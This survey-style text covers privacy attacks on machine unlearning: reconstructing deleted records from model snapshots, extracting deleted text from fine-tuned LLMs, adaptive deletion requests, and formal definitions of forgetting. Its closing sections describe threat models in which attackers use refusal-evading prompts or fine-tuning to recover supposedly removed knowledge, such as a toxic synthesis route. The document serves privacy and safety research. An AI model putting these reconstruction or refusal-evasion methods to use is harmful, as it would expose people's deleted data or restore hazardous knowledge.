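The nearest-neighbours classifier is an easy target, even though it unlearns perfectly. Gao and colleagues trained one on handwritten symbols labelled by language, so that each new image got the label of the closest training example. Their attack queries the classifier with a large set of other symbols before and after each deletion. If a query's label changes, the deleted symbol must have been its nearest neighbour. The attack collects these queries and sets each pixel to black or white by majority vote. It rebuilt 40 of 100 deleted symbols. The classifier assigned the right language to 35 of those 40 reconstructions, but to only one of the images that a similar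 attack produced without using the deletion.

An attacker can also recover deleted text from simple language models that predict each word from the one or two words before it. Deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the word sequences it contained, so the attacker lists every sequence that became less likely and chains them together. For models that use two preceding words, this recovered 97.3% of deleted sentences in full, from a collection of about 42,000. But with a vocabulary of 10,001 words, testing every three-word sequence takes about a trillion queries, so the attack is realistic mainly for someone who holds both models and can read the probabilities directly.

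Sometimes the attacker knows most of a record and wants the rest. In least-squares regression, the predictions for a deleted record before and after deletion err in the same direction, and the error is larger after deletion. The attacker can therefore move closer to the true value by starting at the new prediction and continuing past the old one. With the best choice of distance, this cut the error by about 70% compared with the better of the two predictions.

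### Hiding which record left

Deletion-compliance would prevent all these attacks, but it also requires the collector to hide that a deletion took place. Gao and colleagues propose a weaker form, in which the requester stores two records with the collector and later deletes one. The collector satisfies weak deletion-compliance with error ε if no efficient environment can guess with probability above (1 + ε)/2 which record the requester deleted.

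They compare this to a redacted document, in which readers can see that something is missing but not what it was. The weaker definition also leaves out the collector's memory and covers only what others learn by interacting with the collector. A collector that satisfies this definition withstands the attacks in both games above.

The published sum still fails, because the total falls by exactly the deleted salary. A differentially private model passes if its ε is small enough, with the usual loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues leave open whether other methods could pass while losing less accuracy.

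### Reading a record off the coefficients

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker who sees a linear regression model before and after a deletion can recover the whole deleted record, even though the model has few parameters.

Let x be the list of a person's features, with a constant 1 at the end for the intercept, and let y be the outcome to predict. Least squares finds the coefficients β⁺ that solve

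Cβ⁺ = b,

where C is the data's second-moment matrix (the sum of xxᵀ over all records, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix if the model penalises large coefficients) and b is the sum of yx. Deleting one record (x, y) removes its terms from both sums, so the new coefficients β⁻ solve

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = b − yx.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x.

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. The change in the coefficients, multiplied by C, is therefore a multiple of x. Since the last entry of x is 1, dividing this product by its last entry removes the unknown error and leaves the person's features.

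Suppose the salary service publishes a line that predicts salary from years of experience. Erin has 1 year, Carol 10, Bob 13, Dan 39 and Alice 4. With all five people, the line has a slope of 0.793 and an intercept of 34.77. Without Alice, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 28. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (−0.207, 6.77). The matrix C has rows (1807, 67) and (67, 5), whose entries are the sum of squared years, the sum of years and the number of people. Multiplying C by the difference gives (80, 20). Dividing by 20 gives (4, 1), so Alice had 4 years of experience. The new line predicts a salary of 32 for her, and her actual salary was 20 higher, so she earned 52.

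A real attacker wouldn't know C, because it depends on the private data, so Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records drawn from the same population. On US census data about income, their reconstructions were almost perfect. A leading membership inference attack on a single linear model trained on the same kind of data did little better than chance. The regressions explained only about 30% of the variation in income.

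For other models, the attack runs the Newton step of certified removal in reverse. The attacker multiplies the change in parameters by the matrix of second derivatives, which gives approximately the gradient of the loss on the deleted record, up to sign and scale. In a linear classifier, this gradient reveals the record's features. If the linear model is trained on the outputs of a fixed network or other transformation, the attacker recovers the transformed features and then searches for an input that would produce them. These reconstructions were less exact, but many deleted images were still easy to recognise.

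*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) compares attacks on images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images are identical except for overall brightness. A 2024 attack by Hu and colleagues that uses both the original and unlearned models reached 0.84 to 0.90 on three datasets, compared with 0.50 to 0.66 for a basic attack without the unlearned model.

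Deleting several records at once makes the attacker's task harder, because the right-hand side of the equation above becomes a weighted sum of all the deleted records, which the attacker has to separate. This gives Alice little protection if the attacker already knows the other deleted records.

### Deleted text in language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested whether the same danger exists for large language models. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on a collection of texts. For exact unlearning, they repeated the fine-tuning from the pretrained model without a randomly chosen 10% of the texts. Their attacker knows how each deleted passage begins and tries to make the models complete it.

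The attacker also has both snapshots, or the later one and saved word probabilities from the earlier one. The attack compares the two models' probabilities for each next word and favours words that the deletion made less likely. The table gives the share of deleted passages that each approach recovered in full.

| Deleted texts | Model | Unlearned model only | Original model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
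| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Unlearning worked well against attackers who had only the new model, but it made the deleted text easier to extract for attackers who had also kept the old one. On synthetic medical records, where the attacker might know a patient's name and date of birth, the share of deleted text extracted rose from 14% to 21%.

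Some of these figures may overstate how well the attack would work in practice. Wu and colleagues report the attack's best settings on the same news articles that they use to measure its success, and a real attacker could not check results against the deleted text. Having both models also helped less when the original had trained for longer, because the original had then memorised more and could reproduce more by itself.

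Adding noise to each training step during unlearning reduced the attack's success rate to roughly what it was with access to the original model alone. But with that noise, the unlearned model was barely better on the retained texts than the pretrained model. Mixing in unrelated texts, even ten times as many as were deleted, helped only slightly.

*TRACE* (2026) extends this line of attack to approximate unlearning and drops the assumption that the attacker knows how the passages begin. Its attacker needs the parameters of both models. The paper points out that companies that offer models as a service often keep old versions for debugging, audits or rollback, so the earlier model may still exist even if no customer ever had it.

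### Requests that depend on earlier outputs

So far the attacker has compared snapshots without influencing what the service deletes. But people may ask the service to delete their data because of something a model has revealed. For example, if researchers publish an attack that identifies members of some group in the training data, many members of that group may request deletion.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) defines an "update requester", an algorithm that sees everything the service has published so far and chooses the next record to add or delete. A requester is non-adaptive if its choices don't depend on what the service publishes. Many earlier guarantees cover only non-adaptive requesters, because their proofs assume the deletions are independent of the random choices made in training.

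SISA's sharded training is exact for deletion requests fixed in advance, but it can fail when requests depend on the published model. Suppose a service assigns 1,000 examples at random to 20 shards, and its published predictions let people work out which 50 examples are in shard 3. If the owners of those examples all request deletion, shard 3 ends up empty. Retraining would assign the other 950 examples to shards afresh and leave shard 3 empty with probability 0.95^950, or about 7 × 10^−22, so SISA's result is very different from a retrained system. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the failure in experiments on three image datasets, where sequences of deletions produced models clearly different from retrained ones.

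Their remedy is to hide the random choices. If the published outputs are differentially private with respect to those choices, requests based on the outputs remain almost independent of them. Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for fixed sequences then extends to adaptive ones, with its privacy parameter increased by roughly

ε²m + m√(δ/ε),

up to a constant factor, where m is the number of independent random draws. With m = 1,000 and a tiny δ, this is about 0.1 for ε = 0.01 but 10 for ε = 0.1. In the experiments, noise too small for the theorem was already enough to stop the particular attacks they tried. Methods without randomness don't need the remedy, nor do methods that use only fresh randomness drawn after each request.

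Papers define "adaptive" differently. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls a requester non-adaptive if it ignores every model after the original, even if it has studied the original. If people use the original model to find out who is in shard 3 and then request deletion together, their requests are adaptive under Gupta and colleagues' definition but non-adaptive under this one. A guarantee for non-adaptive requests may therefore cover more kinds of requests in one paper than in another.

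### Deletion without retraining as the reference

Gupta and colleagues still use the retrained model as the target that unlearning should match. In *Forget Unlearning*, Rishav Chourasia and Neil Shah argue that when people choose deletion requests in response to earlier outputs, perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record even to someone who never saw those outputs.

In their example, a service publishes the sum of its users' numbers. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, with a sum of −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with a sum of 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks to leave. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The service recomputes the sum and gets 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. An attacker who knows how users react, and sees only the new sum, can tell whether the dataset once contained −1 or 1. The service has deleted that record in both cases, but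 the new sum still reveals it because the record affected who else left.

Chourasia and Shah therefore drop retraining as the reference. They require that after a service deletes a record, its output be nearly indistinguishable from some random output that doesn't depend on that record, however the requester chose the deletions. A service that replaces its model with a fixed, untrained one would meet this requirement, although it would fail every definition that compares its output with retraining. A separate condition covers whether the model is still useful.

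They also forbid hidden internal state that deleted records may have influenced. A service that saves partial calculations to speed up later deletions can leak a record gradually. In the earlier example, where the service keeps the uncorrected mean of 1,000 numbers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0097 is enough to certify each published value. But if the service publishes 10,000 values with fresh noise in each, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.000097. Someone who knows the other 999 numbers can then easily detect a difference of 0.001.

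Protecting deleted records from adaptive requesters also requires privacy for the people who remain in the dataset. Otherwise, a requester can encode information about one person's record in the choice of whose records to delete next. Chourasia and Shah prove that deleted records are protected from adaptive requesters if the deletion guarantee holds for requests fixed in advance and the outputs are differentially private for the records still in the dataset. Noisy gradient descent can meet both conditions because the noise that protects current records also gradually reduces the remaining influence of deleted ones. Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that some simple services, such as publishing an exact sum or running a bulletin board, cannot satisfy the definition.

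### A random string that gives the record away

The definition in *Forget Unlearning* considers each output separately. Cohen and colleagues show how much this can miss with an algorithm that ignores its data and publishes a random string of bits, z. When someone asks it to delete the record x, it publishes

z XOR x.

If z is 1010 and Alice's record is 0110, the algorithm publishes 1010 and then 1100. Each string on its own is uniformly random and independent of the data, but XORing the two gives 0110, Alice's record.

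The algorithm also satisfies exact unlearning, since training on the remaining data would produce a random string too. Actual retraining would be harmless, because it would draw a new string unrelated to z. However, the algorithm fails the computational unlearning game, because the adversary knows z and x and can therefore compute z XOR x and recognise the unlearned output.

The algorithm needs z when it handles the deletion, so it must either store z or receive its previous output as an input. Chourasia and Shah allow the second option. They also exclude attackers who compare outputs from before and after a deletion, on the grounds that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover what a service published before the request. The example therefore doesn't contradict their theorems, but it shows that their definition can't protect Alice from someone who saved the earlier output.

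### Certifying the whole sequence

Several papers from 2026 compare the entire sequence of published models with the sequence that retraining would have produced. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, call this pathwise certification, as opposed to pointwise certification, which covers each model separately. After T deletions it requires

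(unlearned model 1, …, unlearned model T) ≈ (retrained model 1, …, retrained model T),

where ≈ means (ε, δ)-indistinguishable and the service adds the same kind of noise to both sequences. The XOR algorithm fails this test as soon as a second record leaves, because its successive outputs differ by exactly that record. The published sum passes, since retraining would give the same totals in the same order. Pathwise certification thus limits what the sequence reveals beyond what retraining would reveal, and retraining can already reveal everything.

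Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, certify the sequence with Gaussian trade-off curves, and their guarantee also covers adaptive requests. If the service certifies each release with parameter μₜ, the whole sequence has parameter

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T²).

A hundred releases, each with μₜ = 0.1, together give μ = 1. If unlearning and retraining are equally likely beforehand, an attacker who sees one release can tell which was used at most 52% of the time, but one who sees all hundred may be right up to 69% of the time.

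Keeping μ fixed over many releases requires more noise. If the service draws independent noise each time and allows for up to M deletions, Kuang and Xia find that the worst-case variance is about M/5 times the variance needed for a single release after M deletions. For 100 deletions, that is about 20 times the variance, or 4.5 times the standard deviation. Their alternative is a random walk, in which the service keeps the old noise and adds a little more at each release. The new noise only has to hide the change in the approximation error since the last release. For large datasets, the random walk needs about the same variance as a single release.

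These results apply to models with a fixed number of parameters and a single minimum. Every update is one Newton step from the original model, so the service has to keep that model, which was trained on the data of everyone who has since left. Chourasia and Shah forbid this kind of stored state.

The random walk also adds too little noise to stop a differencing attack. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise has a standard deviation of about M²/n² after M deletions from n records for μ = 1, whereas deleting one record typically moves the parameters by about 1/n. With a million records and 100 deletions, the standard deviation is about 10^−8 and the shift is about 10^−6. The noise hides the difference between approximate unlearning and retraining, but the shift from deleting Alice's record is about 100 times as large as the noise.

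Shang and colleagues study models with about as many parameters as examples, and let the service delete a fixed fraction of its data one record at a time. Each update starts from the previous model, so errors can build up. They use independent noise. For a given error, the noise needed to certify a whole sequence of T deletions grows with √T, so 100 deletions need ten times as much noise as one. More accurate updates can offset this increase. The table gives the largest number of Newton steps needed per deletion.

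| What the service carries over | Pointwise certification | Pathwise certification |
|---|---|---|
| The unpublished model, without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published model, with noise | 2 | 3 |

Carrying over only the published model requires an extra step because the noise from one release becomes an error in the starting point for the next. In simulations of logistic regression with 1,200 examples and 300 parameters, the model at the start of the 300th deletion was on average about 3,350 times as far from the retrained one as the method allows. The first Newton step reduced this distance to 139 times the limit, and the final update brought it well within the limit. In a harder simulation with uneven data, the Newton method certified the sequence with less than 1% of the computation gradient descent used, although 14 of 3,000 deletions needed extra work after the third step.

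Shang and colleagues assume that the order of deletions is fixed in advance and leave adaptive requests for future work. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) makes a stronger assumption. It requires deletion requests to be independent of the published models, and it also requires requests from outside a given group to follow the same pattern whether or not that group's data was ever in the training set. This excludes cases where one person's deletion request leads family members to request deletion too.

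## Whether one person's deletion exposes those who remain

A differencing attack exposes the person who asked for deletion, but a deletion can also expose someone who stayed. Suppose the salary service publishes the median instead of the sum, and uses the lower of the two middle values when it has an even number of users. The five salaries are 29, 38, 41, 52 and 67, so it publishes 41. Alice, who earns 52, asks for deletion. The remaining salaries are 29, 38, 41 and 67, so the service now publishes 38, which is Carol's salary. The deletion has exposed Carol's salary without any request from her, even though the service has matched retraining exactly.

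Cohen and colleagues discuss the median in their 2026 paper, but concede that the exact median reveals somebody's salary even if nobody leaves, so perhaps the service should never have published it. Similarly, if a service published nothing while it had five users and its whole dataset once it had four, one deletion would expose everyone who remained, but the fault would be in the choice of what to publish. Careless algorithms are also weak evidence that deletion itself exposes people. For example, if a service draws its noise from the same random seed after every deletion, each output may be private while the outputs together are not. A convincing example would be a task that a service can safely perform once, but that no algorithm can perform both accurately and safely when people start leaving.

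### Counting modulo 3

Cohen and colleagues prove that such tasks exist. They adapt an attack from *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021), a paper about services that must keep publishing results as their data changes.

Each record is a number from 1 to n, and numbers may repeat. The service has to estimate how many of the n numbers occur 2, 5, 8, 11, … times (counts that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3). Adding or removing one record changes the correct answer by at most 1, so noise of about 1/ε is enough to make a single answer differentially private.

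Other people's records form a secret set that contains each number at most once. The attacker has contributed 3n copies of every number. In this example, n = 4, so the attacker has 12 copies of each number, and the secret set is {2, 4}. The table shows how often each number occurs as the attacker deletes its own records.

| Attacker's action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
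| None yet | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Deletes two copies each of 1 and 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Deletes one more copy each of 1 and 2 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 0 |

After the first deletions, only the number 2 leaves a remainder of 2. The attacker can therefore infer from the answer 1 that exactly one of the numbers 1 and 2 is in the secret set. In the last row, every count of the attacker's copies is again a multiple of 3, so the attacker can ask about another group of numbers.

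Although noise hides any single number, an attacker can ask about many large, overlapping groups and combine the answers. Cynthia Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin showed in 2008 that n well-chosen questions are enough to reconstruct almost the whole set unless the errors are on the order of √n. With n = 1,000,000, √n is 1,000, but the noise for ε = 0.1 is only about 10. A service that retrains with fresh noise after each deletion would therefore reveal nearly the whole set.

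This attacker needs 3n² records to learn about n/2 others. Cohen and colleagues reduce the number by changing the task. The service now has a fixed list of n questions about the secret set and answers t of them at a time. The attacker's records are blank markers, and the number of markers determines which batch of questions the service answers. A rough count is enough to pick the batch, so a single output can still be private. By deleting markers, the attacker moves the service through the whole list. This takes

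3kn/t markers,

where k is roughly 1/ε. With n = 1,000,000, k = 8 and t = 1,000, the attacker needs 24,000 markers to go after 500,000 other records.

Under the theorem, t can grow almost as fast as n, so the attacker's share can be tiny. The number of markers must grow without limit as n grows, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The attacker still reconstructs almost the whole dataset, even though a single output satisfies differential privacy with ε and δ that shrink towards zero, δ more slowly than is usual. If ε and δ are set in advance, the number of markers must grow faster than ln(1/δ)/ε², which is about 1,150 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−5.

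The proof applies to every method whose answers stay accurate after each deletion, so a better unlearning algorithm would not prevent the leak. To prevent it, the service would have to publish less accurate answers or stop updating them. Retraining satisfies both exact unlearning and certified removal, so neither definition rules out this leak.

That task is contrived, but Cohen and colleagues also attack an ordinary one, k-means clustering of numbers on a line. The service publishes the averages of two clusters and recomputes them after each deletion. The attacker deletes one of its own points from the far right, which moves both the right-hand average and the boundary between the clusters to the left. A point may then switch from the left cluster to the right one. Suppose the left cluster had ten points averaging 3.0 and now has nine averaging 2.8. The totals are 30 and 25.2, so the point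 that switched is 4.8. The service doesn't publish the cluster sizes, but the attacker can often find them by trying values until the equations give whole numbers. In simulations, the attack exposed other people's points several times per run.

### A definition for the people who remain

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects only undeleted records. Let z₀ be the service's first output, y₁, …, yₖ the records it deletes, and z₁, …, zₖ its outputs after each deletion. The service is k-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator such that, for every dataset and every sequence of up to k deletions,

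Sim(z₀, y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (z₀, z₁, …, zₖ).

Here ≈ can stand for statistical, computational or (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. If the simulator exists, someone who has the first output and the deleted records learns nothing more about Bob or Carol from the later outputs. Godin and Lamontagne's simulator receives everything the other users sent, so their definition can't protect those users.

This version fixes the deletions in advance. In a stronger version, the attacker controls a fixed set of records but chooses the next deletion after seeing each output, and may know other facts about the dataset. The strongest version also lets the attacker choose whose records to take over as it goes. The attacker sees the service's updates in the real world, but the simulator in the ideal world does not. The simulator must also take over records in the same pattern as the attacker. Otherwise it could take over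 twice as many and use the extra information to fake the updates.

### Sums pass and medians fail

The exact sum is safe because the simulator can subtract Alice's salary of 52 from the first total of 227 to get the later total of 175. A bulletin board is safe for the same reason, since the simulator can remove the deleted posts from the original board. Any service passes if its first output and the deleted records fully determine its later outputs. This is an advantage over deletion-compliance, which neither the sum nor the board can satisfy.

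A noisy sum protects the remaining users better. The service adds noise once, before its first output, and then subtracts the exact value of each deleted record. If the noise is 3, it publishes 230 and then 178. This noise gives the remaining users differential privacy, and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. If the service added fresh noise to each output, an attacker who knew the deleted values could add them back and average out most of the noise. Reusing the noise also satisfies exact unlearning, because the true sum of R plus the old noise has the same distribution as the true sum of R plus new noise.

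The exact median fails. Cohen and colleagues consider ten records of 0, twelve records of 1, and one record w that is either 1/4 or 3/4. The median of these 23 values is 1. When the attacker deletes one of the 1s, the median becomes w. The simulator receives only the first median and the deleted record, both of which are 1, so it can only guess whether w is 1/4 or 3/4.

One proposal for tasks like this is to give the simulator some extra information about the dataset, which makes the permitted leakage explicit. Another is to publish an approximation. A service can build a differentially private table that estimates how many records lie in any range, then subtract deleted records from the table's counts. It can read an approximate median from the table at any time without looking at the remaining data again. The same method works for other models that depend on the data only through a small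 number of sums.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition places no limit on the first output. A service could publish its entire dataset on the first day and pass, because the simulator would then have all the data. Cohen and colleagues compare this to secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and reveal only the result. The parties must judge for themselves whether that result is safe to reveal. A stricter version would cover an attacker who first looks after some deletions have already happened. That attacker should learn only what follows from the first output they see and the records deleted later.

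Deleted records get no protection either. In the noisy sum, subtracting 178 from 230 still gives Alice's exact salary. Cohen and colleagues argue that Alice should be free to accept that risk if her decision is informed. That is reasonable for a published sum, but few people would know that deleting their data from a regression model can reveal their whole record.

The definition also doesn't require the service to remove anyone's influence. A service that publishes the exact median once and ignores every deletion request is perfectly safe by this standard, since its later outputs only repeat the first. The definition can therefore supplement a definition of unlearning but can't replace one.

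Kaplan and colleagues try to protect both the people who delete their data and those who remain. They require differential privacy for the whole sequence of outputs, so that adding or removing any one contribution or deletion request barely changes the sequence's distribution. They also require that if two histories of contributions and deletions leave the same surviving data from some point on, all outputs from then on have the same joint distribution. A person's contribution and later deletion count as two changes, so the limit on what the outputs reveal about that person is looser than it would be for one change.

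For sums, a standard method from 2010 meets both requirements. It stores a set of noise values and adds a few of them to each output, and which ones it adds depends only on the date. Its error grows slowly with the number of outputs, and some growth is unavoidable for any method that keeps the whole sequence private.

Counting distinct values is harder. Without the second requirement, a private algorithm can track how often values come and go, and add little noise when they rarely do. The second requirement forbids this, because activity that people have since deleted would affect the noise. Kaplan and colleagues prove that the error over T rounds must then be on the order of T^(1/4), even if nobody deletes anything. For T = 100 million, the error is about 100, ignoring constants.

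### The three-way membership game

Experiments on neural networks also suggest that deletions can expose the remaining data. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, found that removing the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack made some previously safe examples vulnerable. They warned that unlearning could harm the privacy of other users.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, May 2026) turns the question into a game with three possible answers, adapting a two-way game that Hayes and colleagues had used for forgotten data.

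1. The challenger trains a model on D, chooses a forget set F, and runs the unlearning algorithm.
2. It picks one of three groups at random: examples the model never saw, examples in F, or examples in R.
3. It draws an example from that group and gives it to the adversary.
4. The adversary queries the original and unlearned models and guesses the group.

Blind guessing succeeds a third of the time. The adversary has only black-box access and can't choose F. It uses the probability each model assigns to the example's correct label. This should be high in both models for a retained example, high before unlearning and lower after for a forgotten one, and low in both for an unseen one. The adversary trains its own pairs of models on similar data to learn how to tell the three cases apart.

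The table gives results for ResNet-18 with full retraining as the unlearning method. The last two columns show how accurately the retrained model classifies images.

| Dataset | Correct guesses | Retained examples found at 5% false alarms | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 59.3% | 12.7% | 97.8% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0% | 44.3% | 98.2% | 31.1% |
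| TinyImageNet | 92.5% | 99.97% | 99.98% | 12.7% |

The attack did best against models that had memorised their training images and generalised poorly to new ones. When Fu and colleagues used models with little overfitting both before and after unlearning, the adversary guessed correctly only 37.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on CINIC-10. A developer is unlikely to deploy a model that classifies only 12.7% of new images correctly, so the TinyImageNet result is weak evidence about the risk in real services.

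Fu and colleagues also ran an older membership inference attack on each model separately. On CIFAR-100, it recognised 82.0% of retained examples as training data before retraining and 92.7% afterwards, although another table in the paper gives 90.7% for the same test. Their own attack, which uses both models, recognised 95.7%. These figures count only retained examples, so an attack that labelled more of everything as training data would show the same rise. The false-alarm rate is therefore also needed to judge the attacks.

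*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing undeleted-safety, because it compares an attacker who has both models with one who has only the original. The attacker asks the service to delete 5% of the training data and then tries to tell retained examples from unseen ones. The figures average the accuracy on the two groups, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset and network | Original model only | Both models |
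|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 82.1% |

The second model clearly helped the attacker, even though the service retrained from scratch. The SVHN results are more persuasive than the CIFAR-10 results because accuracy on new images fell by less than one point on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, retraining ResNet-18 without 5% of its data lowered that accuracy from 81.3% to 67.1%, far more than such a small deletion should, and the attack relies on exactly this kind of change on unseen examples. Some of the attacker's gain may also have nothing to do with deletion, since any second model trained on nearly the same data gives the attacker more information about that data. Retraining on all of D and repeating the attack would show how much of the gain is unrelated to deletion.

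Differential privacy stopped both attacks but made the models much less accurate. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues, it lowered the attacker's success rate to about 52% and the models' accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points. Fu and colleagues got a better balance between protection and accuracy from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. For a small network on CIFAR-10, it lowered correct guesses from 62.9% to 43.9%, while accuracy on new images fell from 68.0% to 63.2%. Unlike differential privacy, dropout has no proof that a better attack would also fail.

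## From removing data to removing knowledge

All the definitions so far concern a listed set of records. A developer may instead want a model to lose a fact or an ability, whichever records it came from. Suppose 50 texts in the training data explain how to make a certain toxic compound, and F contains one of them. Retraining without that text unlearns it perfectly, but the new model can still explain how to make the compound because it was trained on the other 49.

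Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that knowledge is hard to remove because a developer can't locate it as a single item in the dataset. A developer can find one scientific paper and remove it before training, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is what they call latent information, a pattern that the model learns across many items.

If a model is differentially private, the unlearning algorithm U can return it unchanged and still count as having removed any one text, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing the knowledge would take a substantial change. They also cite experiments on corrupted training data, where methods designed to remove listed examples failed badly if developers had found only some of the corrupted ones.

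### How cryptographers define knowing and learning nothing

Cryptographers have defined what it means for a program to know something. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested the "proof of knowledge" in the 1980s, and Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave it a general definition in 1992. A program knows a secret if an efficient algorithm, called the knowledge extractor, can recover the secret by running the program. The extractor may do things an ordinary user can't, such as rewinding the program to an earlier state and giving it a different input.

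Claus Schnorr's identification protocol is a standard example. A program must show that it knows a secret number x. It picks a random number r and commits to it without revealing it. The verifier sends a challenge c, and the program must reply with r + cx. (The real protocol keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.) If r = 5 and x = 7, the reply to the challenge 2 is 19, which reveals nothing about x because r is random. The extractor rewinds the program to the moment after it committed to r and sends the challenge 3. The reply is now 26, and subtracting 19 gives the secret, 7.

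Bellare and Goldreich also tie the extractor's running time to the program's success. If the program convinces the verifier with probability p, the extractor's expected time may be at most

(a polynomial) / (p − κ),

where κ, the knowledge error, allows for programs that convince the verifier by luck. Whether the program would ever volunteer the secret is irrelevant. By this standard, a model that refuses a question still knows the answer if some efficient procedure can get it out.

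Goldwasser and Micali had earlier defined what it means to learn nothing. Under their definition, semantic security, for every efficient attacker who sees an encrypted message m there is another efficient attacker who doesn't see it and does almost as well:

Pr[the first attacker works out f(m)] ≤ Pr[the second attacker works out f(m)] + μ(λ).

This must hold for every property f of the message, with μ negligible. If 90% of messages are "yes", both attackers can be right 90% of the time even when the encryption is secure. Brimhall and colleagues based their unlearning game on semantic security, but the secret in their game is which algorithm produced which model.

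### A candidate definition

Two papers come close to a matching definition for trained models. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition with a different reference model. Let S be all the examples in D that show some behaviour. F needs to contain only a representative part of S. Unlearning the behaviour succeeds if U(A(D), F) is indistinguishable from a model trained on D without S. In the chemistry example, U receives one text but must match a model trained on none of the 50. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) use no reference model and instead limit how well an attacker can infer the fact from the unlearned model.

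The following construction combines these ideas with the knowledge extractor, and neither paper states it. Take a fact with value v and a budget B that caps queries, computation and extra data. For a model M, let

rec(M, B) = the highest probability with which any procedure within budget B recovers v from M.

An unlearned model M₁ no longer knows the fact, up to a tolerance η, if

rec(M₁, B) ≤ rec(M₀, B) + η,

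where M₀ is a reference model that never learned it.

Every model satisfies the definition as it stands, because for a fixed fact one possible procedure ignores the model and prints v, so both sides can reach 1. Cryptographers avoid this by drawing the secret at random after fixing the attacker's algorithm. A researcher can do the same with invented facts, for example by giving each of many fictitious people a salary drawn from ten equally likely values. No procedure chosen before the draw can then recover a salary from the reference model more than 10% of the time, whatever its budget. If one succeeds 40% of the time on the unlearned model, that refutes any claim with η below 0.3, and the researcher doesn't need to train a reference model to show it. Real facts, such as a synthesis route, can't be redrawn, so for them the definition also needs an assumption about what the attacker doesn't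 already know.

Certified removal implies the candidate if it uses the right reference. Recovering v is an event like any other, so if M₁ and M₀ are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, then for every budget

rec(M₁, B) ≤ e^ε · rec(M₀, B) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, the 10% in the salary example becomes about 11%. The converse fails because a model that adds a deletion notice to every answer is easy to tell from the reference, yet may hold no trace of the fact. An untrained model also passes, so the candidate needs a separate condition on usefulness.

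### Which model never learned the fact?

In the hard case, the usual retrained model is not a valid reference, because it learned the fact from the other 49 texts. A model trained without S is valid, but someone has to list S. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that this may be impossible, since the examples in F don't determine which behaviour to remove. One text about the compound could stand for that compound, for toxic compounds or for chemistry in general. Developers who start from a large pretrained model may not even know what it was trained on. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude from their definition general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which may come from so many kinds of examples that there is no natural set to remove. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) notes that a fact or concept often has no explicit representation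 in either the model or the data.

Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of him and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might work, but it would remove far more than Spiderman. The choice of what to remove can determine whether an unlearned model passes. It passes easily if the reference still contains a lot of information about Spiderman, but it may fail if the reference lacks information the unlearned model was supposed to keep, because the target can be inferred from that information.

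### How much effort counts?

If the attacker may ask only one direct question, a model can pass the test by refusing to answer. An attacker with unlimited data and computation can find the missing texts and train on them, which recovers the fact from the reference model too.

Published threat models lie in between. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) assumes either a black-box attacker, who sends prompts designed to get around refusals and sees only text, or a white-box attacker, who fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set. Both attackers have limited queries and computation and no access to the original model. Some methods that erase concepts from a model's internal representations also assume a tightly limited attacker. Triantafillou and colleagues note that these methods guarantee erasure only against a chosen class of predictors,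 such as linear classifiers.

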